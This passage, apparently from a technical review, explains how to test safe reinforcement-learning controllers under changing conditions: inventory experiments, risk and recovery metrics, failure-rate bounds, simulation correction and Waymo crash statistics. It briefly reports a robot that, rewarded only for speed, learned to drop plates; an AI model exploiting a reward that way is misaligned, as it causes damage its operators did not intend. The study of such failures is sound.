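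Shortages can also change demand. In the suite's goodwill scenarios, average demand shrinks by 10 per cent after each period with a shortage and grows by 1 per cent after each period without one, so it takes about eleven periods without a shortage to make up for one shortage. Demand tends to recover only if at least 91.4 per cent of periods have no shortage. Otherwise, it tends to sink towards a fifth of its starting level.

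When shortages drive customers away, the same stock covers more of the remaining demand, so the service level in a safety test may improve because the controller has already failed. Reporting sales as a share of the demand that would have existed without any shortages would reveal this failure.

### Evidence from real sales

Real sales records contain irregular changes that a simulator's designer might not think of. Replaying them is also less of a problem here than in driving, because a depot's orders usually don't affect what customers want, except when shortages lose their goodwill.

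Barati and Hu use 30 days of sales of one item at one Walmart store, chosen for its strong variation. They rescale the sales to an average of 20 a day and feed them into their simulated networks. The demand pattern is real, but the delivery times, capacities and prices are not. One month of sales for one item is also weak evidence of how often large shifts occur.

*Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) uses sales data from Corporación Favorita, a large grocery chain in Ecuador. The method replays past demand, calculates how a small change in each order would have changed the total financial cost, and adjusts the ordering policy accordingly. In four problems where the optimum was known or bounded, its average cost was within 0.35 per cent of the optimum or bound. On the Favorita data, in a model where customers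 do not wait for missing goods, it consistently beat rules that forecast the range of possible demand and order enough to cover a chosen share of it.

This is better evidence for learning than Barati and Hu's results, because the competing rules also used a neural network to forecast changing demand. But the rules set orders with simple formulas and did not plan across many possible futures, so the comparison left out the strongest kind of planner. It also measured money and had no separate safety limit. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) also uses the Favorita data. Its policy takes the same inputs as a forecasting system and turns them directly into orders.

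Sales records leave out demand that the depot couldn't meet, which matters for safety because a shortage can hide the rise in demand that caused it. A depot with 100 units sells 100 whether customers want 101 or 160. Alvo and colleagues cite research in which only 9 to 22 per cent of shoppers were willing to wait for a missing item, so a shop's backlog would reveal little of its unmet demand. Barati and Hu use the Walmart record only in scenarios where customers wait, which avoids treating sales as full demand in a lost-sales model.

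*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) addresses unannounced changes in demand. Its algorithm actively checks whether demand has changed and uses its existing data to estimate how other order-up-to levels would have performed. The strength of its guarantees depends on whether customers wait when stock runs out and whether deliveries take time. A test should therefore include both customers who wait and customers who leave, because a controller that relies on a growing backlog to detect a shift may miss it when customers leave.

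There is less evidence from working businesses. Alvo and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the same training technique outperformed Amazon's internal baselines. That supports the technique's commercial value, but showing that a controller stays safe after a shift in demand would require a different trial, in which comparable products or warehouses kept using the existing rule over the same period. Without that comparison, a fall in shortages might only mean that demand had fallen.

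### Combining constraints with an unannounced shift

A better test could combine SafeOR-Gym, which supplies the constraint costs and the exact solver, with gym-invmgmt, which supplies changing demand and strong planners. A tester could train a policy on the depot with average demand of 100, then raise the average to 130 or lower it to 70 partway through a run. The trained policy, the re-forecasting rule and the strongest planner would all receive the same sales history and no warning of the shift. Each run would be paired with another that has the same random variation in demand but no shift.

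The test would record overfilled deliveries, backlog and missed demand separately, since the rise in demand mainly causes shortages and the fall mainly causes overfilling. An exact solver given the future demand would show which violations were avoidable with perfect information. A fairer standard would be the strongest planner, given the new average demand but not the week-to-week variation. If that planner meets both limits and the trained policy does not, the policy has failed either to detect the shift or to respond to it. Repeating the run with the new average supplied to the policy would distinguish the two.

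## What should these tests measure?

A test of safety under change needs several measures because each misses failures that another catches. Average constraint cost, which most test suites report, can hide both rare episodes with very high cost and harm that begins only when conditions change. In the table, *C* is the constraint cost of one episode and *d* is the cost limit.

| Measure | How to count it | Failure it exposes |
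|---|---|---|
| Probability of any violation | Share of episodes with *C* above 0 | Frequent small breaches |
| Average constraint cost | Total cost divided by number of episodes | Too much harm overall |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average *C* in the worst episodes, such as the worst 5% | Rare episodes with very high cost |
| Severity | Damage from each violation on a stated scale | Serious harm that counts no more than a light touch |
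| Smallest margin | Shortest distance to any hazard during a run | Near misses |
| Excess cost after a change | Total amount by which mean cost exceeds *d* after the change | Harm that earlier safe episodes would dilute |
| Detection delay | Time from the change to the first alarm | A controller that still acts on old conditions |
| Recovery time | Time from the change until cost stays within *d* | Slow adaptation, or none |
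| Shield intervention rate | Share of steps on which the shield changes the action | A policy that is safe only because of its shield |
| Safe success rate | Share of episodes that complete the task with no violation | Success through harm, or safety through inaction |

### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose two controllers each run for 100 episodes. The steady controller incurs one unit of constraint cost in every episode. The erratic controller incurs 100 units in one episode and none in the other 99. Both average 1 unit per episode, but over its worst five episodes, the steady controller still averages 1 while the erratic one averages 100/5 = 20.

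This average of the worst cases is the conditional value at risk. For the worst share α of episodes, it is

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes does not exceed. In practice, the tester sorts the episodes by cost and averages the top ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, instead averages all results at or above a chosen percentile, which can go wrong when many episodes have the same cost. The erratic controller's 95th percentile is zero, so every episode qualifies and the answer is 1 instead of 20.

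The probability of any violation reverses the ranking, because the steady controller has a violation in 100 per cent of episodes and the erratic one in 1 per cent. Most operators would prefer the steady controller if one unit is a scuffed parcel and 100 units is a crash, but they might prefer the erratic one if every episode with a violation requires the same lengthy inspection.

Whether a controller passes can also depend on α. The erratic controller's CVaR is 10 for the worst tenth of episodes, 20 for the worst twentieth and 100 for the worst hundredth. Under a limit of 25, it passes the first two checks and fails the third, so the tester should choose α before seeing the results.

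A limit on average cost gives only weak protection against bad episodes. Because constraint cost can't be negative, CVaR is at most the average divided by α, so an average of 25 still allows an average of 250 in the worst tenth of episodes. A limit on CVaR gives much stronger protection. If the worst tenth averages no more than 25, at most one episode in ten can exceed 25. This bound on the probability of violation requires no assumption about the cost distribution's tail, whereas *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) derives a more complicated bound by assuming the tail has a particular shape.

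In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the worst tenth for five standard methods on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. Across the nine combinations of method and task they tested, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. However, eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on average, so they would have failed on the usual measure anyway. The exception was CPO on the simplest Goal task, which had a mean of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. It earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

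On a box-pushing task, two other methods had mean constraint costs of 20 and 8 but averaged 204 and 76 over their worst tenth of episodes, so nearly all the cost fell in those episodes. Both again earned almost no reward. An acceptable mean can therefore hide severe episodes, but the clearest cases are policies that barely do the task.

### Harm that begins with a change

Suppose a controller completes 990 episodes with no constraint cost. Conditions then change, and each of the next ten episodes has a constraint cost of 50, twice the limit of 25. The average over all 1,000 episodes is only 0.5, and the average over the worst tenth is only 5. Both averages are below the limit, even though every episode after the change exceeded it.

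The tester therefore has to record when the change happens and analyse the episodes after it separately. If *C̄*ₖ is the mean cost, over repeated runs, of the *k*th episode after the change, the excess cost over *K* episodes is

$$X=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ \bar C_k-d).$$

In the example, *X* is 10 × 25 = 250. If we dropped the maximum and included the earlier episodes, the total would be −24,500, which would look like a large safety surplus. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before.

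The tester should average over repeated runs before applying the formula. The delivery vehicle's limit is 0.1 close passes per trip, so a trip with one close pass exceeds the limit by 0.9. A vehicle with one close pass in every ten trips exactly meets the limit, but applying the formula to each trip separately would give it an average excess of 0.09 per trip.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports a related figure, the average excess among only the episodes that violate the limit. This average can rise when a controller improves. If ten episodes exceed the limit by 5 units and one exceeds it by 50, the average excess is about 9. If the controller then eliminates the ten small violations, the average rises to 50, even though the total excess falls from 100 to 50.

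### Detection and recovery

Detection delay helps distinguish a controller that fails to detect a change from one that detects it but responds badly. The delay means little without the false alarm rate, because an alarm that is always on has no delay.

Suppose the delivery vehicle takes the fast route on half its trips when that route's risk doubles, so the chance of a close pass rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per trip. An alarm that sounds after three close passes in ten trips has a 7 per cent chance of sounding in any ten trips before the change and 32 per cent in any ten after it. Requiring four close passes reduces these chances to 1 and 12 per cent. For a policy with no alarm, the tester can record when its average behaviour first moves in the right direction, for example by taking the fast route less often.

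Measuring recovery time requires a rule for when recovery is complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends waiting until the policy has stayed within its limits for several evaluations in a row. For example, if the limit is 25 and the mean costs after a change are 60, 20, 45, 40, 22, 21 and 20, the first safe value comes in the second episode, but the first run of three safe values begins in the fifth. If a controller has not recovered when the test ends, as in the 1,000-episode example, the tester should report the recovery time as more than ten episodes rather than drop the run from the average.

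In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measure how many training epochs a method takes to return to its limit after each violation. Their environments don't change, so they are measuring recovery from the method's own training errors. Averaging over violations can make a method look better when it breaks the limit more often. One violation lasting five epochs gives a mean of 5, but adding twenty violations of one epoch each lowers the mean to 1.2. They also report the share of epochs in violation, which would show the increase in violations.

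*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports three violation rates from a simple simulation of merging traffic: the rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change, the rate from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it, and the highest rate in any 1,000 steps. A method that combined a training penalty with a shield had the lowest early rate, at 4.4 per cent of steps. The shield alone had the lowest later rate (3.1 per cent) and the lowest peak (3.4 per cent).

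The measures are useful, but two problems weaken the results. In the main experiment, traffic conditions change with probability one half at every step, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 further changes, which leaves no time to recover from any one of them. Tomashevskiy accepts that the measures do not show recovery from an isolated change. The published figures also conflict with the stated formulas. With the shield alone, the early rate is 5.1 per cent and the peak is 3.4 per cent, but an average over 1,000-step windows can't be higher than the highest such window.

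### Near misses and interventions

A controller may avoid every collision in a test by luck, and its smallest margin would show how close it came to one. *DiffCVaR* (2026) measures this margin as the smallest distance during a run between the centres of the robot and any obstacle, minus both radii. As in the drone tests described earlier, it averages the margin over successful runs only. A controller that passes obstacles at 0.5 metres in 60 runs and crashes in 40 therefore scores better than one that passes at 0.3 metres in all 100. If each crash counts as zero, both controllers average 0.3 metres, and only the collision rate distinguishes them.

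Distance also doesn't account for speed. A one-metre gap closes in one second at 1 metre per second, but in a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second.

The shield intervention rate shows how much of a system's safety comes from the shield. If the shield overrides 5 per cent of actions before conditions change and 40 per cent afterwards, the policy is no longer safe by itself, even if violations stay at zero. A low rate can mean either that the policy is choosing well or that the shield is missing the hazard, and the violation count distinguishes the two. The tester should also count the steps on which the shield finds no safe action, because safety then depends on a fallback.

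### Grading the severity of harm

A robot that sets a plate down gently and one that drops it both bring the plate into contact with the counter once. A count of contacts treats them alike, and the robot-arm tests described earlier show that the count also depends on how the tester defines a collision. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, grade the damage instead. Their software gives each object in a simulated home a health score from 100 (undamaged) to 0 (destroyed) and reduces it for excessive force, extreme temperature or contact with liquid. For force, each simulation step subtracts

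$$D=\Lambda\,\max(0,\ aF_{\parallel}+bF_{\perp}-E).$$

*F*∥ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and *F*⊥ is the rest, as in a squeeze. The weights *a* and *b* set the object's sensitivity to each, *E* is the load it can bear unharmed, and Λ is the damage per unit of load above that. For a plate, *a* is 1, *E* is 50 and Λ is 10. An impact force of 40 does no damage, 52 removes 20 points and 60 destroys the plate.

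When Balaji and colleagues rewarded a robot only for getting a plate to its target, it learned to drop the plate because that was quickest. With a penalty for damage, it placed the plate safely in more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with almost none without the penalty.

The grades depend on values that people set by hand, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the computed damage may differ from real damage. In their settings, a beer bottle is as fragile as a wineglass and breaks at less than a third of the load that breaks a wine bottle. Eight of the 18 listed items, including the laptop and the wineglass, lose all 100 points in one step if the load is a single unit too high. The score for these items is close to a yes-or-no answer and depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set.

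The formula also subtracts damage at every step without adjusting for the step's length, so halving the step would double the total subtracted for the same steady squeeze. Because all objects share one scale, a destroyed wineglass counts as much as a destroyed laptop. The scale does not cover injuries to people.

Tests on a physical robot give the approach some support. Balaji and colleagues compared two policies on shelving a cereal box and pouring water, with 20 trials each. The policy trained only on demonstrations with little simulated damage behaved unsafely in 15 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent for the policy trained on demonstrations by people who could not see the damage scores. This suggests that the simulated scores identify real hazards, such as spilling water on a laptop, but it does not show that a health score of 50 corresponds to any particular amount of harm.

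### Success without violation

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a large pre-trained robot policy, and reported how often it completed each task with and without damage.

| Task | Completed (%) | Completed without damage (%) | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92 | 4 | 33.6 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92 | 12 | 41.5 |
| Open a single door | 92 | 32 | 50.7 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20 | 20 | 29.3 |

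The first three results would look excellent if the tests measured only completion. In the last task, every successful run was free of damage, but health averaged only 29.3 across all runs. If health stayed at 100 in the successful runs, it averaged less than 12 in the failed ones. Testers should therefore report the percentage of runs with each of four outcomes: safe success, harmful success, safe failure and harmful failure.

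The definition of "safe" has to stay the same across experiments. In the GR00T tests, it means no damage at all, but in another set of tests by Balaji and colleagues, it means that every object's health stays above 95. A robot that takes three points off a table's health would fail the first test and pass the second.

Safe success is an especially useful measure when conditions change. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that rewards may change just because the safe path has become longer, whereas the number of goals reached remains comparable across conditions.

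### One score or several

A single score lets people rank controllers, which helps an operator who eventually has to choose a controller. When researchers report many measures, they can emphasise whichever favours their own method. In Tomashevskiy's results, for example, the combined method comes first on some measures and the shield alone on others.

A single score lets progress offset harm. Suppose a score gives one point per delivery and subtracts five per collision. A vehicle with 100 deliveries and ten collisions scores 50, higher than the 45 scored by a vehicle with 45 deliveries and no collisions. VentureBeat (2019) quotes OpenAI making the same point about training, that a fixed fine may not deter collisions if the pay per trip is high enough.

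Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers can't know in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. This argument is about training, and a score calculated afterwards cannot stop a policy from learning. But such a score still lets deliveries make up for collisions, as happened in SafeOR-Gym's ranking, which ranked two policies first although both were far above the limit.

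A tester can rank controllers without such an exchange by first removing every controller that exceeds the limit. Belouadah and colleagues do this when they pick the best method on each task. On one task, where the limit is 25, a method called IPO earned a reward of 1.13 with a constraint cost of 34.7, and their own method earned 0.70 with a cost of 23.4. Their method ranks above IPO despite its lower reward because IPO exceeded the limit.

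Near the limit, random variation can decide which methods pass, as on the CRAX navigation task. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the uncertainty range to be within the limit. The APPO method, which passed on another of Belouadah and colleagues' tasks with a cost of 24.97 ± 0.8, would then fail. The stricter rule is appropriate when people could be hurt, because it requires stronger evidence that a controller stays within the limit.

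### Whose limit, and whether learning counts

Ray and colleagues describe the cost limit as a setting that a human selects, and that choice can change which controller exceeds the limit more often. The steady controller never exceeds a limit of 25 per episode, but it exceeds a limit of 0.5 every time. The erratic controller exceeds either limit once in 100 episodes.

Developers have an interest in a lenient threshold, so the people exposed to the harm, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in it. Whoever chooses the threshold should do so before the test. It can be reasonable to revise it later, as when the default driving thresholds penalised safe human drivers, but the tester should then publish results under both versions. Publishing the cost of every episode would let readers apply their own thresholds.

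Ray and colleagues also recommend reporting the average constraint cost over all of training, alongside the final policy's reward and cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. If a vehicle keeps learning on the road after a change, the test should count every violation that occurs while it learns.

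Final scores can favour methods that behave unsafely during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods during training on the easiest level of each CRAX task. P3O had the highest average learning efficiency but also the most excess cost on all but one task. If training continues after a change, the tester should also retest the policy under the old conditions, in case it has forgotten how to handle them.

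### Fair comparisons

The earlier comparison of delivery policies also applies to a controller that adapts. Suppose the fast route's risk doubles to 0.4, the limit stays at 0.1, and the delivery vehicle responds by taking that route on three in eight trips instead of half.

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested controller | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Same policy with no adaptation | 8 | 0.20 |
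| Controller told of the new risk | 7 | 0.10 |
| Simple rule: always take the slow route | 6 | 0 |
| Vehicle that stays in the depot | 0 | 0 |

The tested controller has adapted only halfway. The controller that knows the new risk meets the limit, so the remaining excess of 0.05 was avoidable. That controller has information the others lack, so it is a reference for what was possible, not a competing method.

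The simple rule should receive the same information as the tested controller. Here it earns less but stays within the limit, so an operator who cannot accept violations should prefer it. The vehicle in the depot has no violations either, but stopping can be harmful. A parked vehicle may block a road, and an insulin controller that stops working endangers its patient.

Researchers should also tune competing methods as carefully as their own. Tetteh and Fleming tested their method, OQ-SAC, with a fixed penalty chosen separately for each task. It kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit on three of four velocity tasks in every training run. But in a smaller comparison with one run per setting, ordinary Lagrangian methods also produced safe policies on velocity tasks when trained with a stricter limit than the one used in testing. A new method should have to beat a standard method with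 this kind of safety margin, since the comparison takes little extra work.

### What to report

A report on a test of safety under change should give:

- what changed, by how much and when, and whether the controller received notice or trained further
- the definition of a violation, the cost limit, who chose them and when
- the probability of any violation, average cost and CVaR, separately for before and after the change, with the value of α and the number of episodes
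- the severity of harm on a stated scale, and the smallest margin in every run, including crashes
- excess cost, detection delay, false alarms and recovery time, including runs that never recovered
- how often the shield intervened and how often it found no safe action
- the shares of safe success, harmful success, safe failure and harmful failure
- the same figures for a simple rule, a controller told of the change and a controller that stops
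- the constraint cost of every episode, including those during any learning outside a simulator

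## How much testing would support a claim that a controller is safe?

A controller that gets through 20 trials without a failure could still fail on one trip in eight. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

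A controller with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. The table gives the exact bound, as a percentage, for test records with no failures and with a few.

| Trials | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 21.6 | 34.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

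Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies of robot policies report success rates from a small number of physical trials, such as 20 to 40. At 95 per cent confidence, 40 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 7 per cent. For the *DODGER* humanoid, which made a single walk among pedestrians without a collision, the upper limit is 95 per cent.

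A controller can also be safe enough and still fail the test. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure. A controller that fails on 0.5 per cent of trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. One that fails on 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. If the tester instead plans about 775 trials and allows up to three failures, the evidence is equally strong and the chance of passing for the controller with the 0.1 per cent failure rate rises to 99 per cent. The tester has to fix the number of trials and the definition of a failure before starting.

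The trials must also be independent samples of the conditions the controller will meet in service. A thousand runs on the same ten street layouts provide strong evidence about those layouts, but may provide little more evidence about streets in general than ten trials would.

### Miles without a death

Road deaths are so rare that the same rule demands enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to cover

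$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years. A single death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

Showing that the car is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND, the research institute where Kalra and Paddock worked, for a figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 per cent improvement. By a rough calculation, human drivers at the US rate would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and cars that were 20 per cent safer would cause about 44. Chance alone typically moves the second count by six or seven, so the difference is only just large enough to be convincing.

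Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to support a claim that a controller matches that benchmark.

The human rate also varies by place. Waymo's research on 50 urban areas, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The average for all the areas was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. If the death rate varied by the same factors around 1.09, the 275 million miles would become about 825 million in Boston and 92 million in Memphis.

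Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries, because fleets at the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distance. Fleets have since grown. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about two and a half years. But most of those miles come after the cars enter public service, so they cannot support the decision to put them there.

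### When the controller or its surroundings change

The 3/*n* rule assumes that nothing changes during the count. Suppose the delivery vehicle completes 1,000 trips without a failure, receives a software update and completes another 100 without a failure. If the update made no difference to safety, all 1,100 trips count and the bound is 0.27 per cent. If it may have affected safety, only the last 100 count and the bound is 3 per cent. The tester cannot determine from the trips alone which figure applies. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never complete enough trips on one version to support a strong claim about its safety.

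Waymo pools all its software releases when it publishes crash rates, because splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect on road safety, but the pooled rates are weaker evidence about the current version, which may have driven only a small share of the miles.

A change in conditions causes the same problem. Suppose all 1,000 trips took place on dry roads, and 5 per cent of future trips will be icy. If the operator knows nothing about how the vehicle handles ice, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 100, or about 5.3 per cent. Twenty clean trips on ice would cut this bound to about 1 per cent, a far larger reduction than another 1,000 clean trips on dry roads would give. However, the combined bound would have a confidence of only about 90 per cent, because either of its two parts could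 be wrong.

Counting clean trips also leaves out what engineers already knew. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that the realistic question is how much evidence driving adds to what a developer already has. Suppose earlier tests and analysis make an engineer 90 per cent sure that a controller fails on one trip in 10,000, and leave a 10 per cent chance that it fails on one in 100. After 300 clean trips, her confidence in the lower rate rises to 99.4 per cent. The count alone would have shown only that the rate is below 1 per cent. The 99.4 per cent figure depends on the initial 90 per cent, which an update to the controller also weakens.

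### Testing dangerous cases more often

Most ordinary trips reveal little because nothing dangerous happens. A tester can stage dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then give each result less weight, a method known as importance sampling. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iF_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if trial *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of that trial's conditions in service, and *Q*(*x*ᵢ) is their probability in the test.

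Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the delivery vehicle on one trip in 1,000, and the vehicle hits the cyclist a tenth of the time. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. The tester runs 1,000 simulated trips and makes a cyclist swerve in half of them, so each trip with a swerve has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the trips with a swerve end in a collision, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 trips for the same precision.

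This reduction in testing depends on knowing how often the dangerous condition occurs. If cyclists actually swerve on one trip in 250, the true failure rate is four times the estimate, and no number of simulated trips will reveal the mistake. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling in simulation to make statistical claims about self-driving policies, but that real conditions are hard to model, which can bias the results.

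The tester also has to know which situations are dangerous. In the example, 500 trips have no swerving cyclist, and each has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. Even with no failures among them, the 3/*n* rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent on such trips, 60 times the estimate. The method can measure a known danger with relatively few tests, but the tester needs other evidence that the remaining trips are safe.

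### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next. If a cyclist who starts 12 metres ahead causes a near miss, the search might try 11 metres and a slightly higher speed, and continue until the vehicle crashes. Scenario generators for driving simulators show that a search can take a few hundred runs to find a failure that would occur once in millions of random trips.

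The number of crashes the search finds doesn't measure how often the controller would fail in use, because the search deliberately returns to situations where the controller does badly. Forty crashes in 500 runs could all involve a situation that occurs on one trip in 1,000 or one in a billion. Running the search longer would also increase the count, even with the same controller.

Estimating how often a discovered failure will happen requires separate data on how often its conditions occur. If they arise on one trip in 10,000 and the vehicle crashes in half of those cases, the overall failure rate is at least one in 20,000 trips. The search doesn't give an upper limit, because it may have missed other failures. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it is good at finding failures. One way to check is to test whether it finds a known fault in a controller.

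Searching for failures helps engineers who want to repair a controller before release. They can also use the results to choose which conditions to oversample in a reweighted test. But the search finds these failures in a simulator, so somebody still has to confirm that each one can happen on the road.

### Correcting simulation with real trials

Simulated runs are cheap but can be wrong about friction, contact, lighting or the look of objects. Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to measure that error and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

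1. Define the range of conditions in which the robot will work, and draw a large random sample from it.
2. Build a simulated copy of each condition and run the policy in all of them.
3. Choose some of the conditions at random and run the real robot in those too.
4. In the conditions with both kinds of run, subtract the simulated score from the real one and average the differences.
5. Add this correction to the average of all the simulated scores.
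6. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of real trials.

With *n* conditions tested both ways and *N* tested only in simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i,$$

where *Y*ᵢ is the real score in condition *i* and *f*ᵢ the simulated one. Suppose the simulated scores average 0.90 overall. In the conditions tested both ways, the real robot averages 0.80 and the simulated one 0.88. The correction is −0.08 and the estimate 0.82.

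If a simulator overstates every score by the same amount, the correction removes the error exactly. But the simulator needs to give lower scores in harder conditions. More simulation helps only if the differences *Y* − *f* between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have the same spread, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Badithela and colleagues tested how well one policy, which had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, and averaged five starting positions per object. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the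 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Matching that width without simulation would have taken more than 80 objects, so adding simulation reduced the real testing needed by over 25 per cent.

A second policy, a large pre-trained model called π₀, had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of just over 20 per cent. When the team left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation gave no benefit. The robot succeeded with most objects from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The same problem may arise with a controller that is already fairly safe, because nearly all its real trials end well and leave little variation for a simulator to predict.

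The mathematical guarantee requires all the conditions to come from the same distribution. The experiments met this requirement only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from digital libraries rather than the collection of real objects. The team removed objects with no real counterpart. They also checked the method by treating one simulator as reality and another as its imperfect copy. As the team added simulations, a rival method's intervals looked more precise but contained the right answer less often, which is dangerous in a safety claim.

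Adding simulations also stops helping after a while. Badithela and colleagues increased the number for π₀ to 50,000, but the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000 because uncertainty about the correction remained. If a failure happens on the real robot but never in the simulator, 60 real trials without that failure rule out only rates above about 5 per cent, however many simulations are run. The method is therefore much more useful for measuring average performance than for showing that a serious failure is rare.

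*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) calculates statistical lower bounds on a safe RL controller's expected performance and safety in buildings the robot has not seen. The controller combines a policy that pursues the task with a backup that uses reachability analysis, and a shield switches to the backup when an action looks unsafe. Its developers also tested it on a real four-legged robot indoors. The bounds apply to new rooms of the kind the robot trained for, not to a warehouse with forklifts.

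### Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis have by far the largest record of real-world operation of any controller discussed here. That record covers whole systems, including sensors, maps, driving software and remote staff, and those systems might not use safe RL at all. A low crash rate is therefore not evidence that a method such as CPO or a learned shield works. But the record does show what is needed to measure safety in service.

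The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study. The study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four counties, weighting the human data to match the places, days and hours in which the cars drive. The weighting matters because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, and Waymo drives a larger share of its miles then. The study finds an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, which would be about 69 to 75 per cent without the weighting.

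The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, reports the results. The comparison uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and leaves out freeways, but it does not match the time of day. Waymo also publishes running totals on its website.

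| Comparison | Driverless miles | Matched by | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Place, day and hour | Injury crashes −82%; airbag crashes −86%; serious or fatal −90% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Urban area and year | Crashes worth reporting to police −68% |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | Place | Injury crashes −82%; airbag crashes −82%; serious or fatal −95% |

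Scanlon and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence intervals are 77 to 88 per cent for injury crashes and 78 to 100 per cent for serious or fatal ones, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Mistakes in matching the two groups are a bigger concern.

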